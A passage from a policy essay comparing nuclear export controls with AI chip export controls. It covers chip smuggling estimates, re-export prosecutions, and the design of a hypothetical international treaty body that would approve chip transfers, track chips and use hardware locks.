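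The reactors China sold to Pakistan are under IAEA safeguards, and Pakistan makes its weapons plutonium in separate reactors of its own. So although the sales have undercut the rule about what a buyer must accept, they have not obviously added to Pakistan's arsenal. A supporter of consent could add that American and French goods in Pakistan remain subject to whatever terms they were sold on. But other suppliers now have very little leverage over Pakistan from threatening to withhold the next reactor, because it can buy from China.

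### The Emirati promise and the Saudi agreement

In 2009, the United Arab Emirates promised the United States that it would not enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, whoever supplied the material. It also agreed to bring into force an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access to sites and information. Kerr and Nikitin quote President Obama's hope that the agreement could serve as a model for the region. The UAE appears to have kept its promise. It now runs four reactors, built by a South Korean company, and imports the fuel. However, it had no enrichment programme to give up and little reason to start one.

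Saudi Arabia would not make the same promise. The Trump administration sent Congress an agreement with the kingdom that neither bans enrichment and reprocessing nor requires an Additional Protocol, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2018, updated September 2026). Congress was still reviewing the agreement at the time of the update. The law allows an agreement with a partner that is not implementing a protocol, but makes it slower. Kerr and Nikitin explain that the President must first report to Congress on why the agreement serves American security, then wait 90 days before submitting the usual proliferation assessment.

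The United States would still have its usual consent rights over American fuel and reactors. But the agreement would give it no say if Saudi Arabia enriched uranium from another country in a plant built without American help.

The case for accepting this is that Russia or China would otherwise sell the reactors on looser conditions. That claim is hard to test, because both the buyer and the American reactor industry gain if Washington believes it. South Korea, the other obvious seller, is a weaker threat because its main export design contains American technology and needs American approval. Accepting the Saudi terms may also weaken American terms elsewhere. The Emirati agreement says the Emirates' terms should be no less favourable than those of any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons, and lets the Emirates request talks if they are. If the Saudi agreement enters into force,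 the Emirates could ask to be released from their promise.

### Counting diverted chips

American agencies at least knew how much uranium they had exported. Before November 2026, most chip sales to countries such as Malaysia needed no licence, so BIS did not have a full list of the chips it might want to trace. Estimates of diversion to China have to start from the few known cases.

The best-known estimate of how many AI chips are smuggled into China was published in June 2025 by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. They put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide because they could count only reported cases and had to judge how many others had gone undetected.

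A month later, the *Financial Times* concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips had reached China in three months. It found servers with eight chips selling there for roughly half a million dollars. At that price, $1 billion buys about 16,000 chips, or 64,000 a year if the trade continued at that pace. This is a minimum based on the deals the reporters could document, so although it falls well within the think tank's range, it doesn't confirm the median.

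Repairs are a third sign that restricted chips are in China. In July 2025, Reuters found about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen that repaired Nvidia's restricted chips, including one that repaired up to 500 a month. But some of the chips arrived before the controls, and we can't estimate how many are in use from the number of repairs without knowing the failure rate.

All three approaches also miss the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and they may miss deliveries made to Chinese subsidiaries outside China before BIS issued its guidance in May 2026.

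One of the largest known evasions involved chips made by TSMC in Taiwan rather than smuggled Nvidia chips. They reached Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that the United States had cut off from advanced manufacturing. TSMC had made them for another Chinese company, Sophgo, which denied any dealings with Huawei. As with the heavy water, an outsider found the evidence after the goods had arrived, when the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor in 2024 and found a TSMC chip inside. Outside researchers later estimated that TSMC had produced between two and three million such chips.

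### Prosecutions for re-export

American prosecutors brought several cases in 2025 and 2026 in which chips passed through a third country:

- In August 2025, they charged two people in California who had allegedly sent Nvidia chips through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, while payments came from Hong Kong and China.
- In November 2025, they charged four people in Florida over about 400 older A100 chips that had allegedly gone to China through Malaysia. Officials stopped later shipments of newer chips.
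- In March 2026, they charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder. A company in South-East Asia had allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers and passed many of them to China. The company Super Micro itself was not a defendant.

The last case matters most for whether a supplier can detect a breach. Prosecutors allege that the defendants set out dummy servers for inspectors to count and moved serial-number labels onto them. If that is true, a site visit falsely reassured the inspectors. At $300,000 to $500,000 for an eight-chip server, $2.5 billion buys between 40,000 and 67,000 chips. If most of them went to China over two years, an estimate of 10,000 for 2024 looks too low.

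In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud under its own law, accusing them of lying to suppliers about where servers would end up. The transactions were worth about $390 million, and some of the servers had gone on to Malaysia. A government that does not enforce American export rules may therefore still punish people who lie to get around them.

Companies can also face large penalties for their own re-exports. In February 2026, Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making machines, agreed to pay BIS about $252 million. It had sent equipment to its subsidiary in South Korea, which shipped it on to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, without a licence.

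These cases show that American law can reach people and companies with something to lose in the United States. They provide much less evidence about whether it can reach a broker in Malaysia who buys from a Taiwanese server maker and never visits America. Such cases also return few chips. In another case, announced in December 2025, a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Officials had seized about $50 million in chips and cash, but the chips that had already reached China stayed there.

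Prices are some evidence that the controls deter buyers or at least burden them. The *Financial Times* found that the smuggled servers cost about 50% more in China than in the United States. If smuggling were easy and safe, competition among smugglers should have pushed that premium down. The premium does not show how many Chinese companies paid it and how many gave up.

### How many other sellers there are

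A buyer refused American chips has fewer places to go than a buyer refused American uranium.

| Step | Main makers outside China | In China |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium mining | More than a dozen countries, led by Kazakhstan and Canada | Some, less than it uses |
| Uranium enrichment | Rosatom, Urenco and Orano | CNNC |
| Power reactors for export | Russia, South Korea, France, the United States and a few others | CNNC and CGN |
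| Machines that print the finest chip patterns | ASML | A prototype |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC, Samsung and Intel | SMIC, some years behind |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | CXMT, at an early stage |
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google and others | Huawei, Cambricon and others |

The governments behind the chip makers in the table are those of the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. The other three are American partners, and most of their companies depend on American technology, which brings them under BIS's rules. In nuclear trade, Russia and China can each supply a reactor and its fuel for decades without American permission. For now, an American refusal is harder to get around for chips than for reactors, although breaches are harder to detect.

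Chinese companies already design usable AI chips and are held back mainly by manufacturing. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies Huawei would make about 300,000 in 2025, more than Kessler's figure. A 910C scores about 12,800 on BIS's scale of processing performance, and Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so 600,000 910Cs would equal roughly 490,000 H100s on that scale.

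That is several times the median estimate of chips smuggled in 2024, but small compared with Nvidia's production. An analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations projected in December 2025 that Huawei's output in 2026 would be about 4 per cent of Nvidia's in total computing power. The 2026 figures are a plan and a forecast, so actual output could differ considerably. Memory, the share of SMIC's chips that work, or both may limit Huawei's output.

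The controls probably explain part of the gap, since China cannot buy the best chipmaking machines, but they also give China a reason to close it. In 2025, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying even the weaker Nvidia chips that the United States was willing to sell. India responded to the embargo it faced by building heavy water plants, many of which broke down for years. By the mid-1990s, it had agreed to sell 100 tonnes of heavy water to South Korea.

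## What an AI treaty body could block

National governments decide who may receive AI chips, and talks between the United States and China have not changed that. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes announcements from both governments that describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and the quoted lines do not mention chips.

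The US-China incident channel is a form of notification. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who said that before the channel can work, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described an agenda of testing practices, human control and incident alerts, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of them. Beijing's account of the meeting did not mention chip controls, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp,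 China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The new American rule on rented computing power took effect the same day.

A treaty body with power over chips is therefore hypothetical, but researchers have written fairly detailed designs for one. Who could stop a shipment depends on small differences in the wording of these designs.

### Approving the shipment or approving the country

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition that would ban large training runs and keep track of nearly all AI chips. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects AI much smarter than people to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the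 coalition. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under a Director-General, whom the Council would appoint and could recall.

Article V of the draft requires a party to give the technical body at least 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and to get the body's approval first. The rule also covers moves within a country, so an American company would need approval to truck chips from Texas to Ohio. It has no minimum quantity, although the draft lets groups of chips with up to the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100s stay outside monitored facilities.

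Article VI sets the default answers:

- For AI chips going to a party, there is a presumption of approval, and the technical body tracks them.
- For chipmaking equipment going to a party, there is no such presumption. The Council must agree by consensus, after assessing the risk that the recipient will divert the equipment or leave the agreement.
- For chips or equipment going to anyone outside the agreement, there is a presumption of denial.

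Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment because AI chips are useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep making them for much longer. They worry about a state that joins, builds a chip industry with other members' machines and then withdraws. The NSG similarly has stricter retransfer rules for enrichment plants than for ordinary reactor fuel.

Non-parties would also need authorisation for many ordinary processors. The draft's category of "advanced" chips starts at the 28-nanometre manufacturing process, which dates from about 2011, so it includes the main chips in most modern phones and computers. Negotiators would have to decide whether it also covers finished phones.

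The voting rules weaken the presumption of approval. The Council can act only by consensus, and each member can also veto decisions of the technical body. If the United States vetoes an approval, the chips stay where they are. If the technical body refuses and China vetoes the refusal, there is still no approval, so the chips presumably stay then too. Either power can therefore stop a shipment but cannot force one through. Articles III, V and VI also set no deadline for the technical body's answer or for a veto. The presumption guides how officials decide an ordinary request, but it does not let B ship without a decision.

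*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency that would check whether states regulate the largest AI models to a common standard. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", a state without a certified regime could not import advanced chips. This resembles the NPT's safeguards condition on nuclear exports. B could send chips to C only if C was certified, but would not have to ask the agency about each sale.

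Belfield would build the agreement in stages, starting with a unique identity for each chip and a registry, then adding chain-of-custody rules and random audits, and finally security features on the chips themselves. This order makes sense because an import ban on C does little if nobody can tell that B's chips have ended up there. The agency could withdraw C's certificate, but that would stop all of C's imports of advanced chips, so members might hesitate to do it over one suspicious sale.

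An international authority could also license individual buyers, approving one data centre in C and refusing another. In 2025, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed a global "pause button" for computing that combines licensing schemes with caps on production and limits built into chips.

A quota would cap how much computing power each buyer may hold. If C's quota is 50,000 H100s and it already has 45,000, it can take only 5,000 of the 10,000 that B wants to send. This avoids disputes over whether C can be trusted, but buyers could still dispute the size of their quotas. It also gives C a reason to hide chips, because each hidden chip lets it receive another. MIRI's draft instead lets the Council limit the world's annual production of AI chips, so that nobody can stockpile them before withdrawing. Both Council members would have to agree, so either could block the limit if it expected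 to gain from a stockpile.

### Ten thousand chips from B to C

Suppose a company in state B wants to sell 10,000 used H100s to a data centre in state C. The chips were designed in state A, the United States. They would have cost about $310 million new, at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give.

In MIRI's draft, no training run may exceed 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach that limit. B's shipment is 625 times as large, so it would need

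730 days ÷ 625 ≈ 1.2 days,

or about 28 hours. The limit is deliberately low, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by Belfield's figure, which would keep the 10,000 chips busy for a little over three weeks. A warning after delivery would have to come quickly. The draft requires each party to update its register of chips only every 90 days, so the register alone could come too late.

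| Rule | Who can stop the shipment | How long B waits | If one major power dissents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice only | Nobody except B and C | 14 days, if the notice period is the one in MIRI's draft | The chips go |
| Supplier consent | A | Until A answers | The chips stay if the dissenter is A, and otherwise go |
| Advance consent | A, by withdrawing its approval | No wait | The chips go, unless the dissenter is A and it withdraws its approval |
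| A body that must agree to approve | Any member | Until every member agrees | The chips stay |
| A body that must agree to block | All the members together | Until the objection window closes, perhaps 30 days | The chips go |

The waiting times depend partly on how governments behave. American regulations require agencies to decide a licence application or refer it to the President within 90 days, but some time doesn't count toward that limit, such as the time an applicant takes to answer questions. The Iran procurement channel took 50 days on average.

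Now suppose that C is an ally of A and a rival of another major power, D, and A and D both sit on the body. Requiring members to agree works well only when A and D want the same outcome. If members must agree to approve a transfer, D can indefinitely keep C from importing chips, however well C behaves. If they must agree to block one, A can protect C's imports even when C has started a banned training run.

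A majority vote would produce a better result in both cases, but in a council of two, a majority requires both members. With five members, the treaty could require three votes to block a shipment, so neither A nor D could decide alone. MIRI's draft allows the Council to add members, but each new member would also get a veto unless the voting rule changed.

A's own licensing rules would still apply after the body approved a transfer. Article VI forbids transfers that the technical body has not authorised, but it does not require anyone to sell. If American law required a re-export licence for C, B would need both the licence and the body's approval. The draft would therefore keep the United States' current veto and add one for China.

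In return, the United States would get a veto over the chips that Huawei sells abroad. At present this looks like a poor trade for Washington, because Huawei's output is much smaller than Nvidia's and China would gain a say over far more chips than the United States would. American leaders would probably accept it only if they wanted the limits on training enough to give up some control over exports. Scher and colleagues do want them that much, and they say openly that their agreement would cede the American lead in AI.

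### New chips, spare parts and upgrades

A treaty body has no customs officers, so it can block a shipment only if a government acts on its decision. B's government would have to stop the shipment of B's 10,000 used chips to C. If B wants the sale to go ahead, other members can punish it afterwards by withholding new chips, but the used chips will already be in C.

The body would have much more control over new supply, because so few companies make the most advanced chips. Under MIRI's draft, monitors would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. They would also monitor production of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. A factory that the technical body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. If C broke the rules, the governments that host the chipmakers could cut off its supply of new chips within days.

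How soon this would affect C depends on how long its existing chips last. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, roughly 200 of them from faulty processors or memory. Even if each of those faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost chips at a rate of about 8 per cent a year. If C's chips failed at a similar rate, it would still have more than 8,000 of its 10,000 after two years without spares. Withholding spare parts is therefore a slow sanction against a data centre. It should work faster against a chip factory, whose machines need regular service from the companies that built them.

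Withholding upgrades would leave C further behind the leaders each year, but C could still do more with its old chips as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year for this reason. If that continued for two years, C could do with 10,000 chips what takes 90,000 now. An embargo is therefore better at preserving a rival's lead than at keeping C below a fixed level of danger. This is why Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research into more efficient training, which is much harder to police than chip sales.

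### Chips that no border check would catch

Once chips are in a country, a body could usually only detect what happens to them, and how well it could do so depends on how many there are. Scher and colleagues think that a site with more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and electricity demand, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with about 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find.

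C's new data centre would be near the limit of what agencies could find from outside. If C spread the chips over a hundred buildings, agencies would probably miss most of the buildings. But C would then find it harder to train one large model, because training requires fast connections between chips, and links between buildings are usually much slower. Better methods of training across distant sites would remove that difficulty, and MIRI's draft restricts research on them too.

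Chips that C makes itself cross no border. If C is a party, it has to admit monitors to its factories. If it is not, the body can watch from outside and ask members to withhold machines and materials. China matters most because it already produces AI chips in quantity. Trump gave Chinese production as the drawback of refusing to sell to China, and KJZZ quotes him as saying, "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves". If China joined, the body could inspect its factories instead of having to detect production from outside, but the inspectors would still depend on Beijing to let them in.

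A rule about shipments also does not cover chips that B keeps and rents to engineers in C. MIRI's draft would let non-parties rent chips in member states, though monitors would check that nobody used them for banned training. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could prohibit such rentals if necessary. A treaty could at least expressly give the body the power to prohibit them, which would avoid the kind of doubt there is about BIS's authority over rentals.

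The draft gives the United States and China another chance to refuse after delivery. A party needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site before it starts any training run above 10²² operations, and either country's inspectors can refuse. This works like a supplier's consent to reprocessing. C must also switch off its chips if monitors can no longer tell what they are doing. But these controls depend on C's compliance, and a government that has decided to break the agreement can expel the inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that detection does not prevent open violations. They rely on sanctions to address those and, if sanctions fail, on stronger action to disrupt the work.

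### Locks on the chips

A lock built into the hardware could stop C's chips without C's cooperation. In one version, the chip runs only while it holds a valid electronic licence, which the body might sign and renew every month. If the body stopped renewing the licences, the chips in C would stop within a month. In another version, the chip works normally until it receives a command to shut down. Nuclear suppliers have never had an equivalent, because they cannot disable plutonium after delivery.

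The type of lock again determines what happens when members disagree. MIRI's draft lists remote deactivation among the methods the Executive Council might use when it cannot verify compliance. The Council acts only by consensus, so China could block the deactivation of its own chips, and the United States could do the same. Remote deactivation would therefore work against third countries but not against either of the two members. If chips instead needed a monthly licence signed by both powers, either one could close every data centre in the world by refusing to sign.

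Nobody has yet shown that such a lock would withstand tampering by a hostile government. Its engineers could open the chip, study it for months and try to extract the secret keys or bypass the circuit that checks the licence. Scher and colleagues say that current technology probably has flaws that owners could exploit. They cite a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that it would take two to five years to develop good mechanisms against a state that cheats secretly but fears exposure. Less secure versions might be ready in months. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress as of late 2025.

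Installing the locks would take longer. Aarne and colleagues thought new chips with secure features might take four years to come into use. Scher and colleagues hope that engineers could retrofit existing chips in one or two years, provided somebody already knows where the chips are. On these figures, robust locks would arrive three to nine years after serious work begins. They would not affect chips that a non-party designs without them. The signing keys would also be a target for theft, because anyone who stole them might be able to keep banned clusters running or shut down legitimate ones.

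Inspectors may be able to impose a cruder restriction sooner, by letting C connect its chips only with slow cables. With the methods of 2025, training a large model required chips to exchange much more data than running one did, so a data centre with slow cables could serve a chatbot but hardly train a new model. Inspectors can also check a cable more easily than a circuit. The limit would fail if developers found ways to train over slow connections. C could also expel the inspectors and replace the cables, though it would first have to obtain enough fast networking equipment.

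### Why governments might refuse, and what supporters can answer

Many governments would consider a foreign veto over their own data centres an intolerable loss of sovereignty. MIRI's draft is open to this objection because it requires approval even for domestic moves. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that before the September summit Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and said that China felt the same.

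Supporters can answer that each party would get the same control over its rivals, and that private companies could keep and use their chips. They can also point to domestic industries that already operate under constant supervision, such as American nuclear power, where the regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial plant. But those inspectors work for the plant's own government, while the draft would give a similar role to a rival's officials. The comparison therefore shows that companies can operate under inspection, but it provides little evidence of whether governments would accept it.

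States outside the Council have more reason to fear that its members would run the body for their own benefit. The United States and China would fund the technical body, choose its head and hold the only vetoes. A country that stayed out could not legitimately obtain AI chips from any party. Scher and colleagues reply that the arrangement reflects who leads in AI, and that a small council can react quickly to new dangers. The first point is realistic, but it does not address the fear. Nothing in the draft would prevent a repeat of the holds that single governments placed on Iraq's imports. The treaty could reduce the risk by requiring written reasons for a veto. It could also let B appeal to an independent panel, as European companies can challenge the Euratom Supply Agency's decisions in court, though neither the United States nor China would readily accept a panel that could overrule it.

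Secrecy matters mainly to companies. A notice of B's shipment would reveal the buyer, the number of chips and where they will be installed, which competitors would like to know. Training runs above the lower threshold would expose much more, because the technical body could inspect all the code and data. To limit leaks, the draft bars inspectors from taking storage devices out of a facility, requires the technical body to log access to data, and allows more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. But the technical body would share information about declared training runs with the American and Chinese governments, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

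A body whose only job was to approve transfers would need to know just the sender, the recipient, the location, and the type and number of chips. It could keep these details from other members, as the IAEA does with safeguards information, but a member with a veto would insist on seeing them. A veto for governments is therefore hard to combine with commercial secrecy, and companies' information would be safer if independent officials made the decision.

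Delay is the easiest objection to put a price on. If B's chips have four useful years left, a 50-day wait uses up about 3 per cent of their remaining life. On a $200 million sale, that is nearly $7 million, not counting the cost of an empty data centre in C. The buyer might pay that for chips it could not otherwise get, but an open-ended wait would be harder to finance.

The treaty could limit the damage by treating silence as approval after the 14 days' notice when chips go to a party in good standing. It could keep the open-ended wait for chipmaking equipment and for recipients outside the agreement. A member that wanted to stop B's shipment would then have to object by the deadline instead of leaving the request unanswered. But an overworked staff might let a bad shipment through, so the technical body would need enough people to check 10,000 chips and their buyer in two weeks.
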